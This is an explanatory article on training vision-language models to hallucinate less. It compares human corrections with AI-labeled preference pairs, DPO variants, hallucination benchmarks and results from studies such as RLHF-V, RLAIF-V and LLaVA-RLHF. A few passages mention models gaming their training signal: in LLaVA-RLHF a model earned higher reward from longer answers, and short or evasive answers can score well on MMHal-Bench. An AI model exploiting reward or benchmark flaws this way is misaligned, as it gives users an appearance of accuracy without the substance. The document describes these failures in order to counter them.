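# Human corrections and AI feedback for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

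## Visual hallucinations and the two sources of feedback

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, help with medical diagnosis and describe scenes to people who cannot see them. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design into three modules. A perceptual module cuts the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A cross-modal module converts those numbers into a form that a language model can use. A response module, which is a large language model, then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

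Vision-language models' answers often contain hallucinations, statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Some of these come from patterns in the training data. In an example from Guo and colleagues, cars and roads appear together so often that a model may report both when the image shows only one.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used "hallucination" more narrowly, for objects that a caption names but the image lacks. Later work extended the term to wrong attributes and relations and eventually, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), to any type of inaccuracy. Omissions still don't count, because a caption is a summary and need not list everything in view.

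Developers can train a model to hallucinate less by giving it feedback on its answers. The feedback can come from people, whose time is expensive, or from another model, called the labeler, which can process far more answers but makes its own mistakes.

### One description with six errors

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a green coat on a bench outside a café. Two bicycles lean against the wall to the left of the door, a dog sleeps at her feet, the window is empty and the sign reads "Harbour Café". A model describes the picture like this:

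> A woman in a red coat sits on a bench outside a café. Three bicycles lean against the wall to the right of the door. A dog at her feet is eating, and a cat sits in the window. The sign above the door reads "Harvest Café".

The table lists the six errors, each with the edit a person would make and the question a labeler would have to answer. The right answer to every question is "no".

| Type of error | Model's words | Human correction | Question for the labeler |
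|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | a cat sits in the window | (deleted) | Is there a cat in the window? |
| Wrong attribute | red coat | green coat | Is the woman's coat red? |
| Wrong count | three bicycles | two bicycles | Are there three bicycles? |
| Wrong position | right of the door | left of the door | Are the bicycles to the right of the door? |
| Wrong action | is eating | is sleeping | Is the dog eating? |
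| Misread text | "Harvest Café" | "Harbour Café" | Does the sign read "Harvest Café"? |

Researchers classify these errors differently, so comparing, say, "attribute" error rates across papers is risky. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treats a wrong count as an attribute error, but *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) treats it as an object-level error. A wrong position is a relation error in the first paper and a scene-level error in the second, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies spatial mistakes as attribute errors. Misread text tends to go in a residual category. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) puts it under "others" and gives the example of a model that misreads the book title "Proverbial Philosophy" as "The Over-Soul".

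Two careful annotators could find the same errors in an answer but mark different words, unless they have rules for how many words an error covers. *HalLoc* (2025) sets explicit rules for where a hallucinated span (a stretch of words in an answer) begins and ends. For an invented object, the span includes only the object's own word, such as "cat" but not "sits in the window". For a wrong attribute, the span includes the attribute and the object ("red coat"). For a wrong relation, it includes both objects and the words that link them.

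### From an answer to a preference pair

The human route here follows Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, a training study built on human corrections. An annotator reads the answer next to the image, rewrites the wrong spans and leaves everything else alone:

> A woman in a green coat sits on a bench outside a café. Two bicycles lean against the wall to the left of the door. A dog sleeps at her feet. The sign above the door reads "Harbour Café".

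This text and the original form a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. The better answer is conventionally called *y_w* (for "winning") and the worse one *y_l* (for "losing"). The two differ only where the annotator made corrections.

The AI route follows Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, a training study built on labels from openly available models. Nobody rewrites anything. The model answers the same prompt several times, with identical settings and different random seeds, and one of the other attempts might be:

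> A woman in a green coat sits on a bench outside a café, with a dog lying at her feet. Two bicycles lean against the wall near the door. A man stands in the doorway. The scene feels quiet and relaxed.

A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, statements that a labeler can check one at a time. It drops opinions, such as the remark about the quiet scene. Each claim becomes a yes/no question like those in the table. The labeler looks at the image and assigns probabilities *p_yes* to "yes" and *p_no* to "no". A claim is rejected if *p_no* is larger. The answer's score is *S* = −*n_rej*, where *n_rej* is the number of rejected claims. An accurate labeler would reject six claims in the first description and one in the second (there is no man in the doorway), which gives scores of −6 and −1. The second description becomes *y_w* and the first *y_l*.

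To limit computation, Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly chosen pairs per prompt. They also discard pairs with very short winning answers until the winning and losing answers differ in average length by less than a word. Short answers make fewer claims that could be rejected, so without this filter, training could simply favor brevity.

In the human pair, the winner is correct throughout if the annotator was careful, and it contains the café's true name. The winner in the AI pair still contains a hallucination, and the name "Harbour Café" appears in neither answer. However, the model wrote both answers in the AI pair, so they share its style and differ mainly in their claims.

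### Four forms of feedback

The four forms of feedback that matter here are ranking whole answers, marking spans, correcting spans, and scoring claims.

Ranking is the common practice for text-only models. Sun and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers and asked which had fewer hallucinations and, if they tied, which was more helpful. This is easy for the two café descriptions, but harder when one answer gets the coat's color wrong and the other gets the number of bicycles wrong. The ranking also doesn't record the correct color or number.

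An annotator who marks spans highlights errors such as "red" and "three" without supplying replacements. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the M-HalDetect dataset, which works roughly this way, with labels on individual clauses. A correction both locates the error and gives the right answer. This is harder for the annotator, who may see that a sign does not read "Harvest Café" without being able to make out what it does read.

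Claim scores give one verdict per statement, but the procedure above reduces these verdicts to a count and uses the count only to choose the preferred answer. Training therefore uses only a ranking of two whole answers, even though claim scores look like the most detailed form of feedback.

The form of feedback and its source are separate choices. People can rank answers instead of correcting them, and in HA-DPO, a method included in the survey by Yu and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 rewrites faulty answers into correct ones. Comparing human corrections with AI claim scores therefore changes both the form and the source, so a difference in outcome may not be due to who gave the feedback.

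### How training uses a pair

The usual training method for such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In words, DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model so that training does not drag it too far from where it began. With an image as part of the input, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

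$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w)-h(y_l))\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

where

- $I$ is the image, $x$ the text prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one;
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it;
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$;
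- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen copy, the reference model;
- $h(y)$ is the log ratio of an answer, which is positive if the model in training gives it more probability than the reference model does and negative if it gives less;
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back;
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

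At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss for every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one, with β = 0.1. The bracket inside σ is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable, if the probability of the worse one falls by a larger factor.

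The formula comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to people's preferences and then train the main model to earn high reward without straying far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ for some reward $r$. They then show that the best model for any given reward satisfies

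$$r(I,x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}+\beta\log Z(I,x).$$

The normalizing constant $Z$ takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the image and prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the limit on how far the model can stray from the reference model now acts implicitly, through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. During training, each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is β times the log ratio, so the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly have the largest effect.

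On-policy data is training text that the model being trained would be likely to produce. Accordingly, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both answers in a pair from the reference model. Pairs can be off-policy from the start because a person or another model wrote the text, or they can become off-policy as training changes the model. RLAIF-V collects new pairs in every round to address this second problem.

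### The four tests

Most of the training studies report results on some mix of four benchmarks. Object HalBench, MHumanEval and MMHal-Bench score free text, while AMBER scores both free text and answers to yes/no questions.

Hallucination in free text can be measured with two rates. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination, and the mention-level rate is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. The distinction goes back to the CHAIR metric of Rohrbach and colleagues, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses both rates. Answer length affects them differently. If every mention had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the mention-level rate would be 5% at any length, but the response-level rate would be about 23% for answers with five mentions and 54% for answers with fifteen.

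**Object HalBench** measures invented objects in detailed descriptions. The version that Yu and colleagues set up for RLHF-V uses eight differently worded requests for a description and 300 random images from COCO, a collection of photographs with human labels for 80 common kinds of object. ChatGPT extracts the objects mentioned in each answer, which are then checked against the COCO labels. The response-level rate excludes answers that mention no COCO object. The café description mentions five (person, bench, bicycle, dog and cat), and only the cat is false, so its mention-level rate is 20% and it counts as one hallucinated response. Without the cat, both figures would be zero, even though the description would still contain the other five errors.

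**MHumanEval**, also from the RLHF-V study, covers more types of error and uses human annotators. It has 146 samples, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark the hallucinated segments and sort them into objects, positions, numbers and others. The results are the percentage of responses with each type of hallucination and the percentage with any type. For RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues measured only the overall rate, to save money. With so few samples, one response changes that rate by 0.7 percentage points.

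**MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, consists of 96 image–question pairs in eight categories, including counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that are not in the image. They chose questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinated. A text-only GPT-4 judges the responses using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer, without seeing the image. It rates each response from 0 to 6, and a rating below 3 counts as a hallucination. Results are given as an average score and a response-level hallucination rate. A failure to answer does not count as a hallucination, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive responses can score well. The judge varies between papers. The RLHF-V study used human judges to determine the hallucination rate, on the grounds that GPT-4 is unreliable here because the written information about the images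 is incomplete. The RLAIF-V study went back to GPT-4.

**AMBER** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures hallucination without using a language model as a judge. People annotated 1,004 images with the visible objects, their attributes, which objects touch, and a list of absent objects that a model might plausibly hallucinate. When a model describes an image freely, a program extracts the nouns and compares them with these lists. It reports the mention-level hallucination rate (CHAIR), the response-level hallucination rate (Hal), the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of absent objects (Cog), and the share of visible objects that the description mentions (Cover). Cover is a useful check because a model can lower the other three rates by saying less.

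The yes/no questions in AMBER cover existence, attributes (state, number and action) and relations. "Relation" means only direct contact, so the questions don't test left and right. Wang and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, and an F1 score that combines precision and recall on the questions whose true answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of zero. RLAIF-V reports results only for the yes/no questions, so its AMBER figures don't cover descriptions.

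## Theoretical arguments about what a correction teaches a model

A corrected answer differs from the original in only a few words, and those words come from outside the model. RLHF-V argues that corrections are unusually informative because they change so few words. Other researchers reply that a model learns little from words it would rarely have written itself.

### The case for local edits

In the RLHF-V study, Yu and colleagues split the difference *Y* between a better answer and a worse one into three parts:

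$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

- $Y_p$ is the behavior that people actually prefer, such as getting the facts right.
- $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to go with the better answers but aren't why people prefer them.
- $Y_n$ is linguistic variation, meaning different ways of saying the same thing.

The sum is schematic, and nobody measures the terms separately, but all three are easy to find in the AI-labeled pair for the café photograph. The winning description gets the coat and the number of bicycles right, which is $Y_p$. It mentions the dog in the same sentence as the woman rather than in a separate one, which is $Y_n$. It also leaves out the sign. If winning answers often leave out signs because the labeler rejects misread ones, the model may learn to ignore signs instead of reading them, which would be $Y_s$.

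According to Yu and colleagues, linguistic variation is noise that doesn't push training in a wrong direction but does mean the model needs more pairs to find the preferred behavior. Shallow bias is worse because the model can reduce its loss by imitating the bias. An annotator who changes just "red" to "green" avoids both problems, leaving only the preferred behavior, $Y_p$.

Corrections probably still introduce some shallow bias. The natural way to correct an invented object is to delete it, so corrected answers will tend to be shorter and mention fewer things. A model could learn from this to say less.

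The argument does not require a human editor. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) make much the same case for text-only models in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their method, CLAIR, a stronger model writes the revisions.

### Giving the corrected words more weight

Plain DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and each token counts equally. Yu and colleagues argue that corrected tokens should count for more, since they show directly what the annotator objected to. Their variant, dense DPO, replaces the log probability of an answer with the score

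$$s(y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$$

where

- $y_u$ and $y_c$ are the unchanged and corrected tokens, and $|y_u|$ and $|y_c|$ are how many there are of each;
- $p(y_i\mid I,x,y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $y_i$ given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it;
- $\gamma$ is a weight greater than 1, which Yu and colleagues set to 5;
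- $N$ normalizes for length, so that longer answers don't get higher scores.

In an answer with 8 unchanged tokens and 2 corrected ones, setting γ = 5 makes *N* equal to 8 + 5 × 2 = 18. The corrected tokens then carry 10/18 of the weight (56%), compared with 2/10 (20%) under equal weights. Answers in the RLHF-V data are longer, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. If the corrections covered 5 tokens out of 64, dense DPO with the same γ would raise their share from 8% to 30%.

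These shares exaggerate how much dense DPO changes, because some of the unchanged text already has no effect in plain DPO. Words before the first edit have the same context in both answers, so the model gives them the same probability and they cancel when DPO subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Unchanged words after the edit don't cancel, since they follow "green coat" in one answer and "red coat" in the other.

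There is also a theoretical reason to think plain DPO can find the important words. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a model trained with DPO implicitly learns a reward for each token, so it can assign some credit to particular tokens even though the labels cover only whole answers.

The measured benefit of dense DPO is small. When Yu and colleagues trained on the same corrections with plain DPO, 57.5% of MHumanEval responses contained a hallucination, against 55.5% with dense DPO, a difference of three responses out of 146. Dense DPO did better on positions (7.5% against 11.6%), worse on numbers (14.4% against 11.6%) and the same on objects. A fixed weight may also not be the best choice. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns the token weights during training, and in one run the top fifth of tokens by weight early in training overlapped by only 33.6% with the top fifth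 at the end. So if corrections have a large advantage, it probably comes from the pairs and not from the weight γ.

### Why marking an error is not enough

Yu and colleagues argue that marking a word such as "red" as wrong is incomplete feedback because it doesn't include the correct answer.

The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model about to name the color of the coat gives "red" a probability of 0.6, "blue" 0.2, "green" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. Training on the mark lowers "red" to 0.3. If the other probabilities rise in proportion, "blue" reaches 0.35 and "green" only 0.175. The most likely answer is now "blue", which is also wrong, even though the loss has gone down. A correction also trains the model to raise the probability of "green", the correct answer.

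When a model mentions an object that isn't in the image, marking the phrase is nearly as good as correcting it, since the right edit is usually to delete it. Corrections matter more for errors in colors, counts, positions and text on signs, where the wrong words have to be replaced.

Marks can still help a lot in practice. In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) trained the model InstructBLIP on the M-HalDetect labels, raising the probability of spans marked accurate and lowering that of spans marked inaccurate. In a human evaluation on 50 images, the truthful share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 83%. But the descriptions also became slightly more generic, as one might expect if the probability taken from specific errors goes to vague wording.

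Training that makes one kind of output less likely without specifying a replacement can make inaccurate text more likely, as another version of Gunjal and colleagues' training suggests. This version also discouraged subjective commentary, such as remarks about the mood of a scene, and the truthful share was 70%. InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of commentary, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that making this sentence less likely led the model to keep generating text after it had no more accurate details to add.

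Training a model on corrections with DPO can make the corrected answer less likely, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

Their theory suggests a problem with local edits, because it predicts that the preferred answer loses more probability when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more alike. Measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs, so a short edit isn't necessarily risky. Still, "red coat" and "green coat" could plausibly be a harmful pair, and training on them could in principle make the model say "blue".

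### The case against text from outside the model

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that corrections have a more basic flaw. The corrected answer is often off-policy, meaning that the reference model would almost never produce it. They start from the objective that DPO is meant to solve:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(I,x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

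Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose training gives the corrected answer $y_w$ a probability of 0.1. Its term in the sum is 0.1 × log(0.1/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$). This is 0.23 if the reference probability is 0.01, 1.2 if it is one in a million, and 4.4 if it is 10⁻²⁰. As the reference probability approaches zero, the term grows without limit, and the other terms can't make up for it.
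2. With a limited reward, the penalty eventually outweighs anything the model could gain from producing $y_w$. The formula for the best model leads to the same place. It is $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, which multiplies the reference probability by a factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays there.
3. DPO never computes this penalty directly. Its effect shows up in the weight of each pair, $\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is β times the log ratio. The weight starts at 0.5. Very unlikely words can gain log probability quickly, since it is easier to double a probability of 0.001 than one of 0.4. So $\hat r(y_w)$ can rise fast, which shrinks the weight.
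4. Suppose the log probability of $y_w$ starts at −100 and training raises it to −60, with β = 0.1 and the worse answer unchanged. Then $\hat r(y_w)$ is 4 and the weight has fallen to 0.018. Training on this pair has nearly stopped, but the probability of $y_w$ is still only $e^{-60}$.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can "never" learn a strictly off-policy answer this way. *P²-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument and calls such learning mathematically impossible.

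Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because language models give every token at least a little probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero. A threshold on the probability of a whole answer isn't much use either, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable, including one the model has just written. The average log probability per token is more informative, and Yang and colleagues measure this in practice.

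Step 2 also depends on the reward being limited, and DPO has no fixed reward. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out which model minimizes the DPO loss for a given set of pairs:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the better and worse answers. If the worse answers come from the reference model and β = 1, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the result is $\pi_w$, the distribution of the better answers, however rare they were to begin with. The proof treats the two answers in a pair as independent, which a correction and its original are not, so this is only a guide. But it suggests that the real obstacle is the slow training in steps 3 and 4, and not a limit on what DPO could learn in principle.

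How much training slows depends on the edit. If "green" has to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, with β = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the pair's weight only drops from 0.5 to 0.40. If the replacement starts at one in a million, as the name "Harbour Café" might for a model that can't read the sign, the weight drops to 0.21. With β = 0.5, the weights would drop to 0.12 and 0.001. A short edit limits the problem to a few tokens, while a full rewrite can spread it over the whole answer.

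Only the likelihood of the new text matters here, not whether a person or a stronger model wrote it. But stronger models don't always keep their edits short. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4V to make minimal changes, but in one of their examples it also added a sentence about Christmas decorations.

Their measurements fit the argument but don't settle it. On 200 heavily revised answers, ordinary DPO barely changed the average log probability of the revised text. The average KL divergence per token between the trained 7-billion-parameter model and its starting point was 0.039. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, first fine-tunes the model to imitate the revised answers, then uses the result as the reference model for DPO. It reduced hallucinations more than DPO alone. But its DPO stage moved the model even less (0.025), although the text was now on-policy, and most of the movement came from the fine-tuning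 (0.276). So small steps seem to be typical of DPO in this setup, and fine-tuning may help mainly because it changes the model more than DPO does.

Removing the reference model doesn't solve the problem with off-policy text. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), methods without a reference model were unstable on off-policy pairs and often made the trained model worse. The penalty for diverging from the reference model is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the problem.

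### What each argument predicts

The local-edit argument is about where two answers differ, and the off-policy argument is about how likely the model is to produce the better one, so both can be true of the same pair. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ reflects the differences between better and worse answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reflects how likely the text was at the start of training.

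If the local-edit argument is right, rewording a corrected answer without changing its facts should make training less efficient, even if the model is just as likely to produce the new wording. If the off-policy argument is right, fine-tuning on the corrections first should help, and the model should learn a coat's color more easily than an unfamiliar name on a sign. Neither argument gives a reason to expect different results from a person and an AI editor who write the same words.

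D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came close to separating the two in an experiment. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts, with GPT-4-turbo as the stronger model. They used DPO and several other losses, including APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the better answer. The table shows the largest gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of a benchmark of hard questions.

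| Source of the pair | Better answer's initial probability | Word overlap | DPO (June / August) | APO-zero (June / August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and a minimal revision by the stronger model | Low | 43% | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| Model's answer and a new answer by the stronger model | Low | 24% | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| Two answers by the model | High | 39% | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
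| Two answers by other models | Low | 18% | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 |

The first two rows support the local-edit argument. In both cases, the better answers come from the same stronger model and start out unlikely, but minimal revisions did far better than new answers. The DPO results give some support to the off-policy argument, since pairs of the model's own answers beat the revisions clearly in June and only just in August. The revisions did better with APO-zero, so a suitable loss can apparently overcome a low initial probability. These scores come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, and the average scores are much lower. The two answers in each of the model's own pairs also overlap almost as much as those in the revision pairs, so the model's own pairs have some of the benefits of a local edit.

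Other text-only experiments suggest that off-policy answers can be useful. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how much on-policy and off-policy pairs raised a model's win rate against reference answers. On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 (9.5 points against 3.1), but off-policy pairs were better for Zephyr, a less developed model (12.7 against 5.6). After one round of off-policy training, Zephyr also gained more from its own answers. In *AIR* (2025), the best results came from pairing one of the model's own answers with one from another model, which is roughly the form of a correction pair.

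On-policy data has a further advantage when training runs for several rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that, with large enough batches, each update makes the model's next samples cover good answers better, which reduces the error of the following update. An AI labeler can judge new samples every round, as in RLAIF-V, while human annotators would have to correct a new set of samples each time.

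A direct test for vision-language models could combine the two properties. An annotator would mark the wrong span, the model would propose several replacements, and the annotator would choose a correct one. The edit would be local and the words would be the model's own, so by both arguments these pairs should work well as training data. If none of the proposals were right, as would probably happen with the café's name, someone would still have to type in the answer.

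## Training studies that used human annotation

Four research groups collected human labels on vision-language models' answers and trained models on them. Their projects are M-HalDetect (Gunjal and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues, 2023), RLHF-V (Yu and colleagues, 2023) and *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the four.

| Project | What annotators did | Amount of data | Models trained | Training method |
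|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect | Marked spans as accurate or inaccurate | 16,000 descriptions | InstructBLIP | Fine-grained DPO, or a reward model that picks the best of many answers |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Chose the better of two answers | 10,000 comparisons | LLaVA | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
| RLHF-V | Rewrote the wrong spans | 1,400 answers | Muffin | Dense DPO |
| MM-RLHF | Scored and ranked several answers | 120,000 pairs from 30,000 prompts | LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL | DPO with a variable β |

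### Marking spans

Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators labeled spans of the text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis" (subjective commentary), and could mark a span "unsure" as a last resort. Words that nobody marked counted as accurate. This saved effort, but presumably some errors that the annotators missed entered the data as accurate text.

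Plain DPO needs two answers to compare, and these labels apply to single answers. Gunjal and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that each span has its own term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta k)\big],\qquad k=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the span is accurate}\\ -r & \text{if it is inaccurate}\end{cases}\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

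Here $y$ is the span and $x$ is everything before it, including the image and the prompt. In the version that worked best, training skips the analysis spans. With the paper's β of 0.5, lowering an inaccurate span's log ratio from 0 to −2 reduces its loss from 0.69 to 0.31.

Their second method leaves InstructBLIP unchanged. They trained a reward model on the same labels to classify each sentence of a description as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. InstructBLIP then generates 64 descriptions of an image, and the method selects the one whose sentences have the lowest average −log *p*, where *p* is the reward model's probability that a sentence contains no hallucination. A description whose three sentences have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.30. An earlier reward model with only two classes gave very high scores to analysis, so it favored descriptions full of commentary.

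In the human evaluation, fine-grained DPO cut the inaccurate share of InstructBLIP's descriptive text from 29% to 17%, and using the reward model to pick the best of 64 descriptions cut it to 13%. The paper reports these as reductions of 41% and 55%. The descriptions the reward model ranked worst of 64 were 47% inaccurate. So InstructBLIP could already write much better descriptions than it usually did, and the reward model could find them even though it classified only 71% of held-out sentences correctly.

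The reward model also worked on answers from models it had not seen in training. Picking the best of 16 lowered the inaccurate share from 19.5% to 16.6% for LLaVA and from 52% to 29% for another model, mPLUG-Owl. (The abstract gives the second reduction as 57%, but these figures imply 44%.)

Picking the best of 64 is slow because the model has to write 64 descriptions for each one the user sees. Fine-grained DPO avoids this extra work, but its benefit depended on how the model's words were selected. When the trained model sampled words in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, 25% of its text was inaccurate. Gunjal and colleagues also ran only one round of labeling and training, so the labels didn't cover any new errors the trained model made.

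### Ranking answers

For LLaVA-RLHF, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers sampled from the same model and chose the better one, which could still contain errors. In one of the worked examples that Sun and colleagues gave them, the preferred answer mentions a man holding an umbrella, which nobody in the picture is doing, but it is still better than the other answer.

The training had three stages:

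1. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on a mixture that included about 122,000 examples from existing human-annotated datasets, such as short questions and answers about photographs.
2. They trained a reward model on the 10,000 comparisons.
3. They used reinforcement learning on 72,000 prompts to make the fine-tuned model produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

In early trials, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the model in training could get a higher reward by writing longer answers. To address this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra facts about each image, which the model in training did not receive. For COCO photographs, these were five captions written by people. If an answer mentions a dog in a street scene but none of the captions does, that is some evidence that the answer is wrong. The researchers also added a length penalty and, for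 questions with a known answer, a correctness term to the reward.

The extra facts seem to have helped. On MMHal-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 out of 6 after fine-tuning, 1.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.1 after reinforcement learning with the extra facts. Those facts included captions written by people, so the project relied on more human labor than the 10,000 comparisons.

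The full MMHal-Bench results are less encouraging about hallucination:

| Model size | Measure | Original LLaVA | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Average score (0–6) | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| 7 billion | Hallucination rate | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| 13 billion | Average score (0–6) | 1.11 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| 13 billion | Hallucination rate | 84% | 55% | 57% |

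All of the fall in the hallucination rate came from the fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning that followed, which used the crowdworkers' comparisons, raised the average score but left the hallucination rate about the same. A difference of one or two points in the rate is only one or two questions out of 96. The score also reflects how informative an answer is, so the comparisons may mainly have taught the model to be more helpful. This fits the results on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, where reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score from 86.3 to 94.1.

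One of the paper's examples of greater helpfulness illustrates the risk. When asked where a photograph was taken, the fine-tuned model answered "the Houston airport". After reinforcement learning, it named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The human-written answer was only that it is an airport in Houston, based on a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas".

### Correcting answers

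Yu and colleagues collected corrections on 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per answer. Training with dense DPO took less than an hour on eight A100 chips.

They also made two changes unrelated to the corrections. They fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of short questions about photographs with human-written answers, and they stopped cropping images at random during training. Random cropping is a common way to add variety, but it can remove an object that the text still mentions.

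The share of responses with an invented object on Object HalBench fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. On MHumanEval, the share with any type of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative fall of 26%. The abstract's figure of 34.8% is the relative fall in object errors alone on MHumanEval.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows how much of this came from VQAv2. The table gives the percentage of responses with each type of hallucination.

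| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| VQAv2 and corrections | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

Across all types of error, VQAv2 reduced the number of hallucinated responses by 14 out of 146, and the corrections reduced it by another 14. VQAv2 brought most of the improvement on errors about numbers, possibly because it contains many counting questions, but the whole improvement on objects and positions came with the corrections.

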